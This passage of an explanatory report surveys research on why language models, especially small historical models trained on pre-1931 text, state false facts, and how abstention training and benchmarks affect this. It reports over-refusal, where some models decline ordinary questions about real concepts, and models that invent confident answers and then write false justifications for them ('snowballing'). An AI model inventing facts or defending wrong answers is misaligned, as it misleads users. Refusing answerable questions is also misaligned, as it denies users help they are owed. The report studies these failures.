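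Facts that often appear together can also make a model look better at reasoning than it is. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model may answer "the United States" without working out the year, because her name and the country often occur in the same text. The researchers therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

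Longer chains need far more practice. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, trained the smallest GPT-2 design from scratch on 500 made-up people with 20 kinds of relation, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They increased the number of training questions until the model could answer new ones:

| Facts to combine | Training questions | Accuracy on new questions | Accuracy with half as many |
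|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 99.9% | not tested |
| 3 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% |

The number of possible combinations of relations caused most of this growth. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, the model learned four-step questions from 20,000 examples. Teaching short chains before long ones also reduced the number of examples needed, though that number still rose steeply. They also found that the model needs more layers as the chain gets longer, so extra text can't fully make up for a shallow model.

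*Grokking in the Wild*, another study from 2025, makes the clearest case that this skill depends on something other than accurate text. It added artificial data to real-world facts to raise the number of conclusions per fact. Even factually incorrect additions often improved logical consistency, because they gave the model practice at combining facts. This method suits a historical model poorly, since the false additions would become part of the corpus. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) continues the research on how well the skill transfers, using Wang and colleagues' artificial world to fine-tune a grokked model on new facts.

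The best general models have become much better at answering multi-step questions without writing out the steps. In January 2026, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested them on questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died (radon, since he died at 86). Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of two-step questions and 34 percent of three-step questions correctly, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 managed 31 and 7 percent. These scores are strong evidence that transformers can combine facts internally, but even Gemini 3 Pro often failed, and both models are vastly larger than TypewriterLM.

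### Problems that are too hard to compute

In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons asked his readers which two numbers multiply to give 8,616,460,799, and said he thought it unlikely that anyone else would ever know. A model trained on text up to 1875 could learn his puzzle and every rule of arithmetic but would still have no quick way to find the answer, which is 89,681 times 96,079. An ordinary computer now finds these factors at once, but a model that has to answer immediately will almost certainly give the wrong ones.

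Some problems defeat every practical method. Kalai and colleagues consider a model that has to decrypt messages without the key. If the encryption is secure, no efficient program can tell a right decryption from a wrong one much better than by tossing a coin. Their theorem then gives a minimum rate of wrong decryptions:

err ≥ 1 − β − 2/(M − 1) − δ

Here M is the number of possible messages, δ is the miscalibration term from the main theorem, and β measures how much better the model does than a coin toss. When M is one million, β is 0.01, and δ is 0, at least 99 percent of the model's answers are wrong. As with birthdays, a model can avoid the bound by giving up calibration and always replying "I don't know".

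Few people will ask a historical model to break a modern cipher, so such requests probably account for very few of its errors. But they show that some false answers would remain however much the text or the model improved.

### How a wrong first word leads to false facts

A wrong conclusion can make a model misstate facts that it otherwise gets right. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions. A third were about whether a number was prime, a third about whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and a third about whether a list of flights connected two cities. More than 95 percent of the time, the models answered "Yes" or "No" before giving any explanation.

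For large enough numbers and flight networks, theory suggests that a transformer can't solve the problem in the single step it takes to produce the first word of its answer. ChatGPT was right 39.9 percent of the time and GPT-4 only 16.6 percent. The models defended their wrong answers with false details. GPT-4 claimed that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 times 745, which is actually 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues showed each model its own false claims in a new conversation, ChatGPT recognised 67 percent of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87 percent.

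In an error called snowballing, a language model gives a wrong answer and then writes false reasons to support it. The model predicts text that fits what came before, and a "No" is usually followed by reasons for the "No". Once the model has written a wrong "No", it is unlikely to continue with a correct calculation that contradicts it.

The accuracy figures could reflect a bias toward one answer, because all the questions of each type had the same correct answer. Every number was prime, for instance, so a model that habitually answered "No" would get all the primality questions wrong. The same habit would help it reject its own false factors when the researchers later asked whether the number was divisible by 3. But it can't explain the results on the senator and flight questions, where the models first wrongly answered "Yes" and then had to answer "No" to recognise the mistake.

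Snowballing can make a reasoning error look like a failure of recall. If a model first says that Victoria was 21 at her coronation, it may then explain that she was born in 1817, even though it gives 1819 when asked directly for her birth year. An investigator who saw only the first reply might blame the corpus or the model's memory for the wrong date.

### Writing out the steps

The usual remedy for these errors is to have the model write out its reasoning before it answers. There is good reason to expect this to work, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next. A model that writes "Hale's wife was Anne Webb" can then look up Anne Webb as if the user had named her. The model also gets another pass through its layers for every token it writes.

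Reasoning step by step works well for counting letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing, spells out the word one letter at a time and correctly finds one D. Each letter in the written list is its own token, so the model doesn't have to count letters inside longer tokens. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, adding "Let's think step by step" to the question removed all the errors about senators and cut the error rate to 10 percent or less for primes and 30 percent or less for flights. General models of 2026 reason far better than the ones in that study, so its error rates are useful mainly for understanding how the mistakes arise.

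But written steps can also contain mistakes. In about 95 percent of the cases where GPT-4 reasoned step by step and still answered wrongly, it made false claims that it could recognise as false when shown them separately. Wang and colleagues tested general models from 2024 on a harder comparison puzzle, with thousands of facts in the prompt and three possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 28.7 percent when it answered immediately and 11.3 percent when it reasoned in writing, mostly because it concluded that the question had no answer. Wang and colleagues' small grokked model, trained on the facts, scored 99.3 percent.

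Putting the premises in the prompt is not always enough either. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that general models tend to guess at random when the prompt also contains irrelevant premises. They trained a three-layer transformer on such puzzles, and it guessed at random for a long time before suddenly learning to ignore the irrelevant premises and reaching 100 percent accuracy. The architecture could therefore support the skill, but only after enough training of the right kind.

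### Learning to reason from old books

A small historical model may not get much practice at working through steps. Most Victorian prose states conclusions and leaves out the steps, although court judgments, sermons and editions of Euclid contain many arguments, and arithmetic books work through many sums. A biographer writes that Victoria was 19 at her coronation without showing the subtraction, so pretraining rewards the model for producing the number straight away.

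The most encouraging evidence comes from talkie, a model trained on text from before 1931. Levine and colleagues found that it scored nearly as well on numeracy as a comparison model trained on modern web text, so the older text seems to teach basic work with numbers about as well as the web does at that size. But both models may have scored low, and a model that does well on short sums may still be unable to chain facts from different documents. Models trained on the web did far better on the Python problems, which often take several steps, but they had also seen a great deal of Python.

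Experiments on artificial corpora suggest that more old text may not give a model enough examples of reasoning to learn from. In Yao and colleagues' study, the model needed 20,000 questions to learn two-step reasoning in a world of 500 people. Wang and colleagues' model needed several conclusions for every fact in its training data and roughly a thousand passes over that data, while TimeCapsule's training stopped halfway through a single pass. Real corpora are far more varied, which may make this kind of reasoning easier or harder to learn, and nobody appears to have measured how many conclusions per fact they contain.

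Builders could supply the missing practice. A simple program can write any number of exercises such as "A man was born in 1812 and died in 1871. How old was he?", with each step of the working shown. These would add no knowledge from after the cutoff, and no false claims about real people, because the man has no name. The program could also check the model's answers during later training, so no modern model would be needed as a judge. The exercises would have to give months as well as years, and include birthdays that fall after the event. Otherwise the model might learn only to subtract the years, and would still give Edward VII's age at his coronation as 61 instead of 60.

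## Declining to answer and inventing an answer

Practice at subtraction won't help a model work out a clergyman's age if the corpus never mentions his birth. The model can avoid guessing only by declining to answer, but models often give an exact date instead. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

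### Where a corpus ends

A model can decline at the right times only if it has learned something about what its corpus leaves out, and pretraining teaches it little about that because books seldom list what they omit. A clergy directory, for example, has entries for the men its editors knew about but doesn't note that another man's birthday is missing. The model therefore learns from many sentences in which "was born on" is followed by a date, and from very few in which it is followed by an admission of ignorance. A person who is unsure whether the directory includes Thomas Hale can look him up, but the model has only its parameters and can't search the text it was trained on.

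In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the formatting that marks a conversation, so that it acted like a base model. It continued with "Pickleball" and a description of the game. The model had no information about anyone called Michael Batkin, but a sentence that begins this way usually ends with a sport, so the continuation was a reasonable prediction. When they asked about Batkin in a conversation, it apologised and said that it could find no definitive record of him. It had learned to do this after pretraining.

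A calibrated base model represents its uncertainty by spreading probability over many possible sports or birthdays. But the reader sees only the one that the software picks.

### Three ways to decline

When a model declines to give Hale's birthday, its response can still contain a false claim about the model, its corpus or the world.

| Reply to "When was Thomas Hale born?" | Subject of the claim | False if |
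|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | the model | the model has stored the date and gives it in response to another prompt |
| "The text does not say" | the corpus | the corpus contains his obituary |
| "There was no such clergyman" | the world | Hale existed |

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses the term "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer from a model that can correctly answer the same question, or an equivalent one, without further training. If a model gives the wrong birthday for Hale but the right one when completing his obituary, answering "I don't know" would also have been false, though much less harmful.

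When a model answers "The text does not say", it is making a claim about billions of words that it can't check. "There was no such clergyman" goes further, because most of the people who have ever lived were never mentioned in print. But sometimes a denial is necessary. If a user asks when Queen Victoria's second coronation took place, the model should reply that she had only one, because "I don't know" would leave the user believing there was a second.

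### Why a guess scores better

Training after pretraining could teach a model to decline, but the tests developers use to compare models discourage it. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know", which scores zero. Even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine use right-or-wrong marking and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but "I don't know" may still score lower under its marking guide than a fair answer that contains inventions.

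Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two rows below show the same results rescored with a penalty for mistakes.

| Per 100 questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 point | −51 | −4 |
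| Score if a mistake costs 3 points | −201 | −56 |

o4-mini scores higher than the other model under the usual marking, despite making almost three times as many mistakes, but scores far lower with either penalty. However, a model that declined every question would score zero and beat both, so a penalty can also reward a useless model.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. The instructions would name a confidence threshold, t, and charge t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, with one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". An answer that the model holds with confidence p then has an expected score of:

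p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when the model's confidence p is greater than the threshold t, so the model should answer above the threshold and decline below it. At t = 0.75, the penalty for a mistake is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer held with 60 percent confidence then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should withhold it. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which contradicts its own formula. With that penalty, answering at 70 percent confidence would have a positive expected score (0.7 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1), even though 70 percent is below the stated threshold.

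Stating the confidence threshold t in the instructions also removes a dispute about how cautious a model should be. A model with 80 percent confidence in an answer can give it when t is 0.75 and withhold it when t is 0.9, so the same model can score best at every threshold. If the instructions omit the threshold, whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher depends on the penalty.

People who build historical models have less reason to try to score well on these tests, but their tuning pairs can have a similar effect. An encyclopedia has no entries on subjects its editors knew nothing about, so pairs made from it will rarely contain an abstention. TypewriterLM's word check would normally reject "I do not know" unless the source passage contained the word "know".

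### Familiar names

Some chat models decline questions about obscure people, and researchers have partly traced how. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues tested two sizes of Gemma 2, a general model from Google, on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activations into many distinct signals, to look for signals that responded only to known names or only to unknown ones.

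The researchers found one signal for known names and another for unknown names, and each worked across all four subjects. The Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" activated the known-name signal, and the non-existent "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown-name signal. When they amplified the unknown-name signal in the smaller Gemma's chat version, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. When they removed the signal, the model declined far fewer. Amplifying the known-name signal made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

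The researchers found these signals in the base model, which suggests that chat training reused an existing distinction. If so, a historical base model may already distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and its builders would only need to connect that signal to a refusal.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Signals that promote a refusal appear to be active by default in every conversation. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates other signals that suppress them, and the model answers "Basketball". Michael Batkin's name doesn't, so the model declines to answer. When the researchers artificially activated the signals for a known answer, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, sometimes chess.

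A model can also invent an answer about a half-familiar name without researchers altering its internal signals. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field by other people. The signals for a known name were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they helped suppress the refusal. When the researchers damped these signals strongly enough, the model declined. It had also declined to name a paper by Joshua Batson, a member of their team whose name was less familiar to it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plainer account of the same research, describes this kind of error as a misfire, in which the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person.

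The talkie model's answer about a "Hermann Josef von Hitler" born in 1870 could be a misfire of this kind. By 1930 newspapers had mentioned Hitler often enough for a model to connect the surname with his party, but they may rarely have printed his date of birth. Nobody has traced how talkie produced that answer internally, so this is a guess.

Familiarity is probably only part of the explanation. Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They needed strong interventions to change the model's replies, and activating the signals for an unknown name did not make it decline the question about Jordan.

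*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) also found that models choosing between a right and a wrong scientist made fewer errors when the wrong one was the more famous, the opposite of what a simple familiarity account would predict. The error rate fell from 34 to 17 percent in one setting of Claude and from 41 to 35 percent in one setting of DeepSeek. This result limits the familiarity account but does not refute it, because choosing between two names is a different task from deciding whether to answer.

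The kind of fact may matter as well. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) proposes that some relations make it easy for a model to produce a plausible value for any name, which hides the gap in its knowledge. In one example, a model placed an invented star, Bolo-03459, in Scorpius. Every star is in one of only 88 constellations.

### How training moves the boundary

Fine-tuning can make a model less reliable on facts it could already recall. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted facts by how reliably PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, could recall them. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples and sampled several answers each time. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer, and divided the rest into three grades by how consistently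 it did. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets with different shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the researchers stopped after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model performed best, it had learned few of the unknown facts and they did little harm. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and its answers to other questions were worse. They summarised the pattern with a linear formula:

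accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the fraction of the tuning set that is known facts the model has fitted, and U is the same fraction for unknown facts. If half the set is known and half is unknown, the formula gives about 41 percent when the model has fitted only the known half and about 36 percent when it has fitted everything.

When the model was tuned only on unknown facts, its accuracy on even the facts it knew best fell from 95.6 percent at the early stopping point to 55.8 percent after 50 epochs. These figures reflect wrong answers in general and don't measure how often the model could have declined to answer.

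Drawing a historical model's tuning pairs from its training corpus may not avoid this problem, because a model that has read a passage once may not have stored its facts. TypewriterLM's builders, who trained it on their small set of pairs many times over, could first run Gekhman and colleagues' test on the base model and remove the pairs whose facts it never gets right.

Developers could also keep unfamiliar questions in the tuning set and change the answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that a tuned model responds to unfamiliar questions the way the examples in its tuning set did. If those examples always gave a confident date, the model will too. A method called R-Tuning uses this tendency by making "I don't know" the correct response to questions the model can't answer.

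In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a version of R-Tuning with reinforcement learning, which samples a model's own responses, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. For R-Tuning, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and relabelled the question "I don't know" if all were wrong. For reinforcement learning, they tried two scoring systems. Both gave +1 to a right answer and −1 to a wrong one, but the first also gave −1 to an abstention, while the second, TruthRL, gave it 0.

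The training method compares each response with the average score of a group of responses to the same question. Suppose a group contains one invented date and one "I don't know". Under the first system both score −1, so training has no reason to favour either. Under TruthRL the abstention scores higher, and training makes it more likely. If the group also contains a right answer, that answer scores highest. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four tests of factual questions, with the abstentions worked out as the remainder:

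| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on right answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without credit for abstaining | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

Models stopped abstaining entirely under both training methods that gave no credit for it. Models trained with R-Tuning and TruthRL abstained about equally often, but those trained with TruthRL gave many more right answers, so they were better at choosing which questions to decline. Per 100 questions, TruthRL led to about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones than reinforcement learning that gave no credit for abstaining.

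*KARL* (2026), however, reports that the same kind of reward, with three fixed levels, often led models to decline every question. One possible explanation is that, under the penalty rule, a one-point penalty sets the threshold for answering at 50 percent, and a weak model may have few answers that reach it. TypewriterLM, for example, got very few events right in its builders' test. Unless it can tell which of its answers are right, it would score best by declining everything.

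Developers can vary the penalty by task. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) deducts λ points for a mistake, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at λ/(1 + λ). This is Kalai and colleagues' rule, solved for the threshold instead of the penalty. The paper suggests a λ of 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives a threshold of 99 percent, and a λ of 1 for homework, which gives 50 percent. A historical model that suggests leads for a researcher to check could use a λ of 0.25, for a threshold of 20 percent.

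*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward to each question instead. It estimates the model's chance, p, of answering correctly, then sets the reward for declining at 1 − p, and lowers it if the model declines too often across a batch. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining could greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. Most historical models are small, so they may benefit less.

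### Questions about things that don't exist

Testing whether a model can decline to answer requires questions that have no right answer. Jung and Gonen built such a test in *PHANTOMBENCH* (June 2026), using 62,411 invented concepts. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms and the rest are names of things such as events, conferences and creative works. A program took real names apart and recombined the pieces, producing "entermolecule chemistry", "Battle for Wagner" and a supposed conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". Jung and Gonen then discarded any phrase that appeared in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text.

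They asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or took place. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response declined. Any response that didn't decline counted as an invention. These are the rates for a sample of about 1,000 invented terms:

| Model | Asked if it exists | Asked what it means | Asked where it originated |
|---|---|---|---|
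| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 26% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4% | 55% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 87% | 85% |

Models often invent an answer when a question assumes a nonexistent concept is real, even if they would deny that the concept exists when asked directly. On the full set, six widely used models invented an answer 16.2 percent of the time when asked whether a concept existed and 33.4 percent when asked what it meant. The study tested no frontier models from 2026, so these rates may not apply to the latest systems.

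Larger models were not reliably better. Qwen 3 improved up to 14 billion parameters, but the 32-billion version did worse. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters invented meanings for 51 percent of the terms, compared with 26 percent for the 8-billion version. According to Kalai and colleagues, a small model can have an advantage because a model with no ability in Māori can decline any question in Māori, while one with limited ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. However, small size does not guarantee less invention, since the smallest Qwen model, with 1.7 billion parameters, invented meanings more often than the 14-billion version.

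Further training on a specialist corpus gave mixed results. SaulLM, a general model adapted to legal text, invented answers to 90 percent of questions about made-up legal terms, compared with 64 percent for the original model. MedGemma, which Google adapted to medicine, invented answers to 47 percent of medical questions, compared with 90 percent for its general counterpart. Training on a narrow corpus therefore doesn't by itself teach a model which terms in the field are real.

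A model can decline to answer a question and still invent information in the same response. Jung and Gonen checked 64 refusals and found that 23 went on to make specific claims about related concepts. Eleven of those 23 contained something false or non-existent.

Models are more likely to refuse a question that has a visible flaw. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of computer code, found that models accepted a misspelled name of a real software package on 14 percent of prompts. They were about seven times more likely to accept a fictional but well-formed name. The familiarity account does not easily explain this difference, since neither name should be familiar. Perhaps the model can correct a misspelling, while a plausible new name resembles the many real but obscure packages in its training data.

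### The cost of declining too often

The models that declined most often in Jung and Gonen's test, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to decline more questions about common, real concepts, so part of their apparent caution was a general pattern of refusing. R-Tuning had a similar drawback in Wei and colleagues' experiment, where it cut Llama's correct answers from 32.1 to 19.9 percent.

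*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that a rule that declines when a name is unfamiliar will decline more often about little-known people and things. In a historical model, such a rule would allow answers about Gladstone but withhold those about Thomas Hale, even if the model had stored Hale's birthday. It would also withhold more answers about women and colonial subjects, whom the corpus mentions less often. Researchers are likely to need a historical model most for such people, because they can easily look up Gladstone elsewhere.

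Whether a doubtful answer is better than a refusal depends on what the reader will do with the answer. A genealogist who can consult a parish register may find a date with a 30 percent chance of being right useful, provided the model labels it as a guess. Someone copying the date into a biography would be better off without it. A vaguer answer can help both readers. A model that can't give Hale's birthday but has stored when he was ordained might still say that he was born in the 1810s. Kalai and colleagues make the same point with the answer "sometime in autumn", which is more honest than "September 30" from a model that knows only the season.

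### Events after the cutoff

Suppose a user asks talkie, a model trained on text that ends in 1930, when the Second World War began. The reply "There has been no second world war" would have been true in 1930 but is false now. "There will be none" is a wrong forecast. "I know of no such war" is accurate if no later text leaked into the corpus. Adding "and my sources end in 1930" would tell the user why the model doesn't know, and would keep the reply from sounding like a denial that the war happened.

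A model trained only on books printed before 1931 can't learn from them that its corpus stops there, so its builders would have to add that fact through tuning or instructions in the prompt. This would spoil the illusion of talking to someone in 1930, so builders who want a convincing period voice could display the cutoff beside the chat window instead. A researcher who wants a forecast would do better to ask "Is another great war likely?" than to ask when the war began, which reveals that it happened. The model can reason about the first question from its corpus, so refusing to answer it would be unhelpful.

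The model must also detect that a question is about something outside its training text. An unfamiliar event may be later than the cutoff, too obscure for the corpus or entirely made up, and the name alone may not show which. Some evidence suggests that a model can at least register that a name is unfamiliar. Ferrando and colleagues tested their signals on 283 song titles released after the models' cutoffs and found the unknown-name signals more active and the known-name signals less active. They acknowledge that some titles might have matched phrases in the training text. "World War" was already a common name for the war of 1914 to 1918, so a question about the second one might register as partly familiar in talkie and lead it to invent an answer.

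A year in the question, such as 1939, gives the model a better clue. Builders could tune it to decline any question that contains a date after the cutoff, but that rule would block some answers the corpus supports. By 1930, for instance, astronomers had predicted the total solar eclipse of August 1999.

Luo and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish sensible refusals from confident inventions, so it can't settle how the existing models behave. talkie's chat version almost never gave correct information about events after its cutoff, but its other replies could have been either.

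### Searching the corpus at answer time

Retrieval addresses the model's inability to search its own training text. Software looks for passages relevant to the question and puts them in the prompt for the model to use in its answer. With a historical model, the software can search the training corpus, which adds no knowledge from after the cutoff. If the model then answers that the corpus does not contain the information, it bases that answer on a search that a person can repeat.

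Retrieval doesn't make a model decline when the passages lack the answer. In Wei and colleagues' tests, it raised right answers from 32.1 to 37.7 percent for Llama without TruthRL training, but wrong answers also rose from 53.1 to 54.1 percent because the model declined less often. Retrieval helped Qwen 2.5 7B much more, reducing wrong answers from 61.4 to 46.5 percent. Llama did best with both retrieval and TruthRL, giving 44.4 percent right answers and 18.8 percent wrong ones. Kalai and colleagues note that marking answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing when a search fails. Even when a model finds the right passage, it may count or subtract incorrectly.

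Jung and Gonen noticed that web search often helped commercial chatbots decline questions about invented concepts, probably because the search found nothing. A rare but real name is harder, because the search may find pages that mention it without answering the question. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests this situation by altering passages and questions. In one example, the model reads that a company called Apex announced an acquisition and is asked whom it acquired. The model should decline because the answer isn't in the passage. Similarly, a search for Thomas Hale could return a report that he attended a funeral, and a model might add a birthday that isn't in the report.

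A search of scanned text can also fail when the text contains the answer. If the OCR software read "Hale" as "Hafe" in the obituary, an exact search for his name would miss it, and the model would wrongly report that the text does not give his birthday. A looser search that allows for misread letters would find the obituary but also return passages about men called Hall and Hare, whose birthdays the model might then give as his.

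## Measuring the errors and tracing one to its source

Published tests of historical models count right answers, so they give only a rough idea of how often the models state something false. A model that misses a question may have invented a fact, answered vaguely or drifted onto another subject. On ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice questions in school science, Luo and colleagues report scores of 30.3 percent for TimeCapsule, 43.3 percent for the base version of TypewriterLM and 55.8 percent for the base version of talkie. Random guessing would score about 25 percent. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with fewer parameters than TypewriterLM, scored 77.4 percent.

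### talkie and its modern twin

A low score could come from the old text, the size of the model or the choice of questions. To isolate the effect of the text, Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same design and amount of computing as talkie, but on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. talkie came close to this "modern twin" on language understanding and numeracy but did worse on knowledge questions.

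Some of those questions concerned things that did not exist in 1930, so talkie could not have learned the answers from its corpus. When Levine and colleagues removed these questions, the gap in knowledge shrank by roughly half.

They suspect that poor OCR and a different mix of subjects explain the rest of the gap. In their experiments, scanning errors greatly slowed learning, which supports the first explanation. The second is plausible too, because talkie's corpus includes patents and case law, which general knowledge tests seldom cover. But the two models' texts differ in many ways, including how often they state each fact and in how many wordings, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributes. Training a third model on web text with artificial scanning errors would show how much of the gap comes from OCR.

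### Recall of dated events

Luo and colleagues built HISTORY-EVENT, a test of a model's recall of its own period and its knowledge of later ones. They collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of the years 1700 to 2025. For the recall questions, they dropped 196 events whose descriptions contained a year and tested Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, a modern Google model, on the other 2,148. They kept the 1,744 events for which Gemini gave the right year and showed some knowledge of what happened. They then asked each historical model whether it knew of the event, what it was and when it took place.

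Gemini also judged the answers. The relaxed standard required some correct information that wasn't in the question, and the strict standard also required the right year. Correct answers about events before a model's cutoff show recall, while correct answers about later events suggest leakage.

| Model | Before cutoff, strict | Before cutoff, relaxed | After cutoff, strict | After cutoff, relaxed | Events before / after |
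|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 2.9% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 719 / 1,025 |
| talkie, chat | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 719 / 1,025 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 576 / 1,168 |
| TypewriterLM, large tuning set | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 576 / 1,168 |
| TypewriterLM, small tuning set | 3.6% | 20.5% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 576 / 1,168 |
| GPT-1900, tuned | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 498 / 1,246 |
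| Mr. Chatterbox | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 492 / 1,252 |
| TimeCapsule | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 394 / 1,350 |

Even the best model failed the strict standard on about two thirds of the events before its cutoff. TimeCapsule's score of zero is weak evidence about what it has stored, because a base model may not respond to a question with an answer. The models were also tested on different sets of pre-cutoff events. The 719 for talkie include events from 1914 to 1930, which fall after TypewriterLM's cutoff.

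Neither standard requires the whole answer to be true. One correct detail can earn a pass under the relaxed standard even if the model invented everything around it. The strict standard checks the year but not the day, so TypewriterLM's wrong date of 27 November 1918 for the founding of Czechoslovakia would pass on that point. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that using Gemini to select questions favours events that a modern model can describe. A 1913 model might be able to describe in detail an 1890 scandal that no Wikipedia timeline mentions.

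### Modern wording

A historical model may also do badly because the questions use modern English. Luo and colleagues tested this with HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending to a description of an everyday scene. They kept only 5,362 examples on fairly timeless subjects, such as cooking and fishing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then rewrote scenes in older prose, for example changing "baking cookies" to "baking biscuits at the hearth". This produced 2,048 examples.

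| Model | Timeless subjects, modern wording | Rewritten in older prose |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM, base | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| GPT-1900, base | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| talkie, base | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.2% | 54.0% |

Removing modern subjects had made little difference to the scores, but rewording the examples did change them, except for talkie, whose small rise was not statistically significant. Rewording can't simply have made the examples easier, because the two modern models did worse on the reworded versions. TypewriterLM's score rose by 3.8 points, about a third of its original margin over guessing. But HellaSwag tests common sense rather than facts, so this doesn't show how much of the poor recall on HISTORY-EVENT comes from Wikipedia's wording.

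### Recognising an answer and producing one

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (September 2026) avoided some of these problems by taking nearly all their answers from period texts. Their benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia published in 1897. One asks what title Philip V held before he became king of Spain, and the encyclopedia's answer is Duke of Anjou.

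They scored models in two ways. In likelihood scoring, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the period answer and to several wrong ones. In free generation, the model wrote its own answer and a model judge compared it with the period answer. The table gives results for filling gaps in passages and for a group of questions on knowledge and inference.

| Model | Gaps, by likelihood | Gaps, written freely | Knowledge, by likelihood | Knowledge, written freely |
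|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 39.5 | 1.5 | 44.0 | 20.3 |
| talkie, chat | 37.4 | 6.3 | 25.1 | 22.6 |
| talkie's modern twin | 18.2 | not reported | 34.1 | not reported |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 7.3 | 37.0 | 25.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 93.0 | not reported | 96.1 |

When scored by likelihood, talkie's base model did best of the seven open models tested. It beat its modern twin on knowledge, where it had trailed in Levine and colleagues' tests, so which twin scores higher on knowledge evidently depends on who wrote the questions. In free generation, talkie did far worse than the large commercial models.

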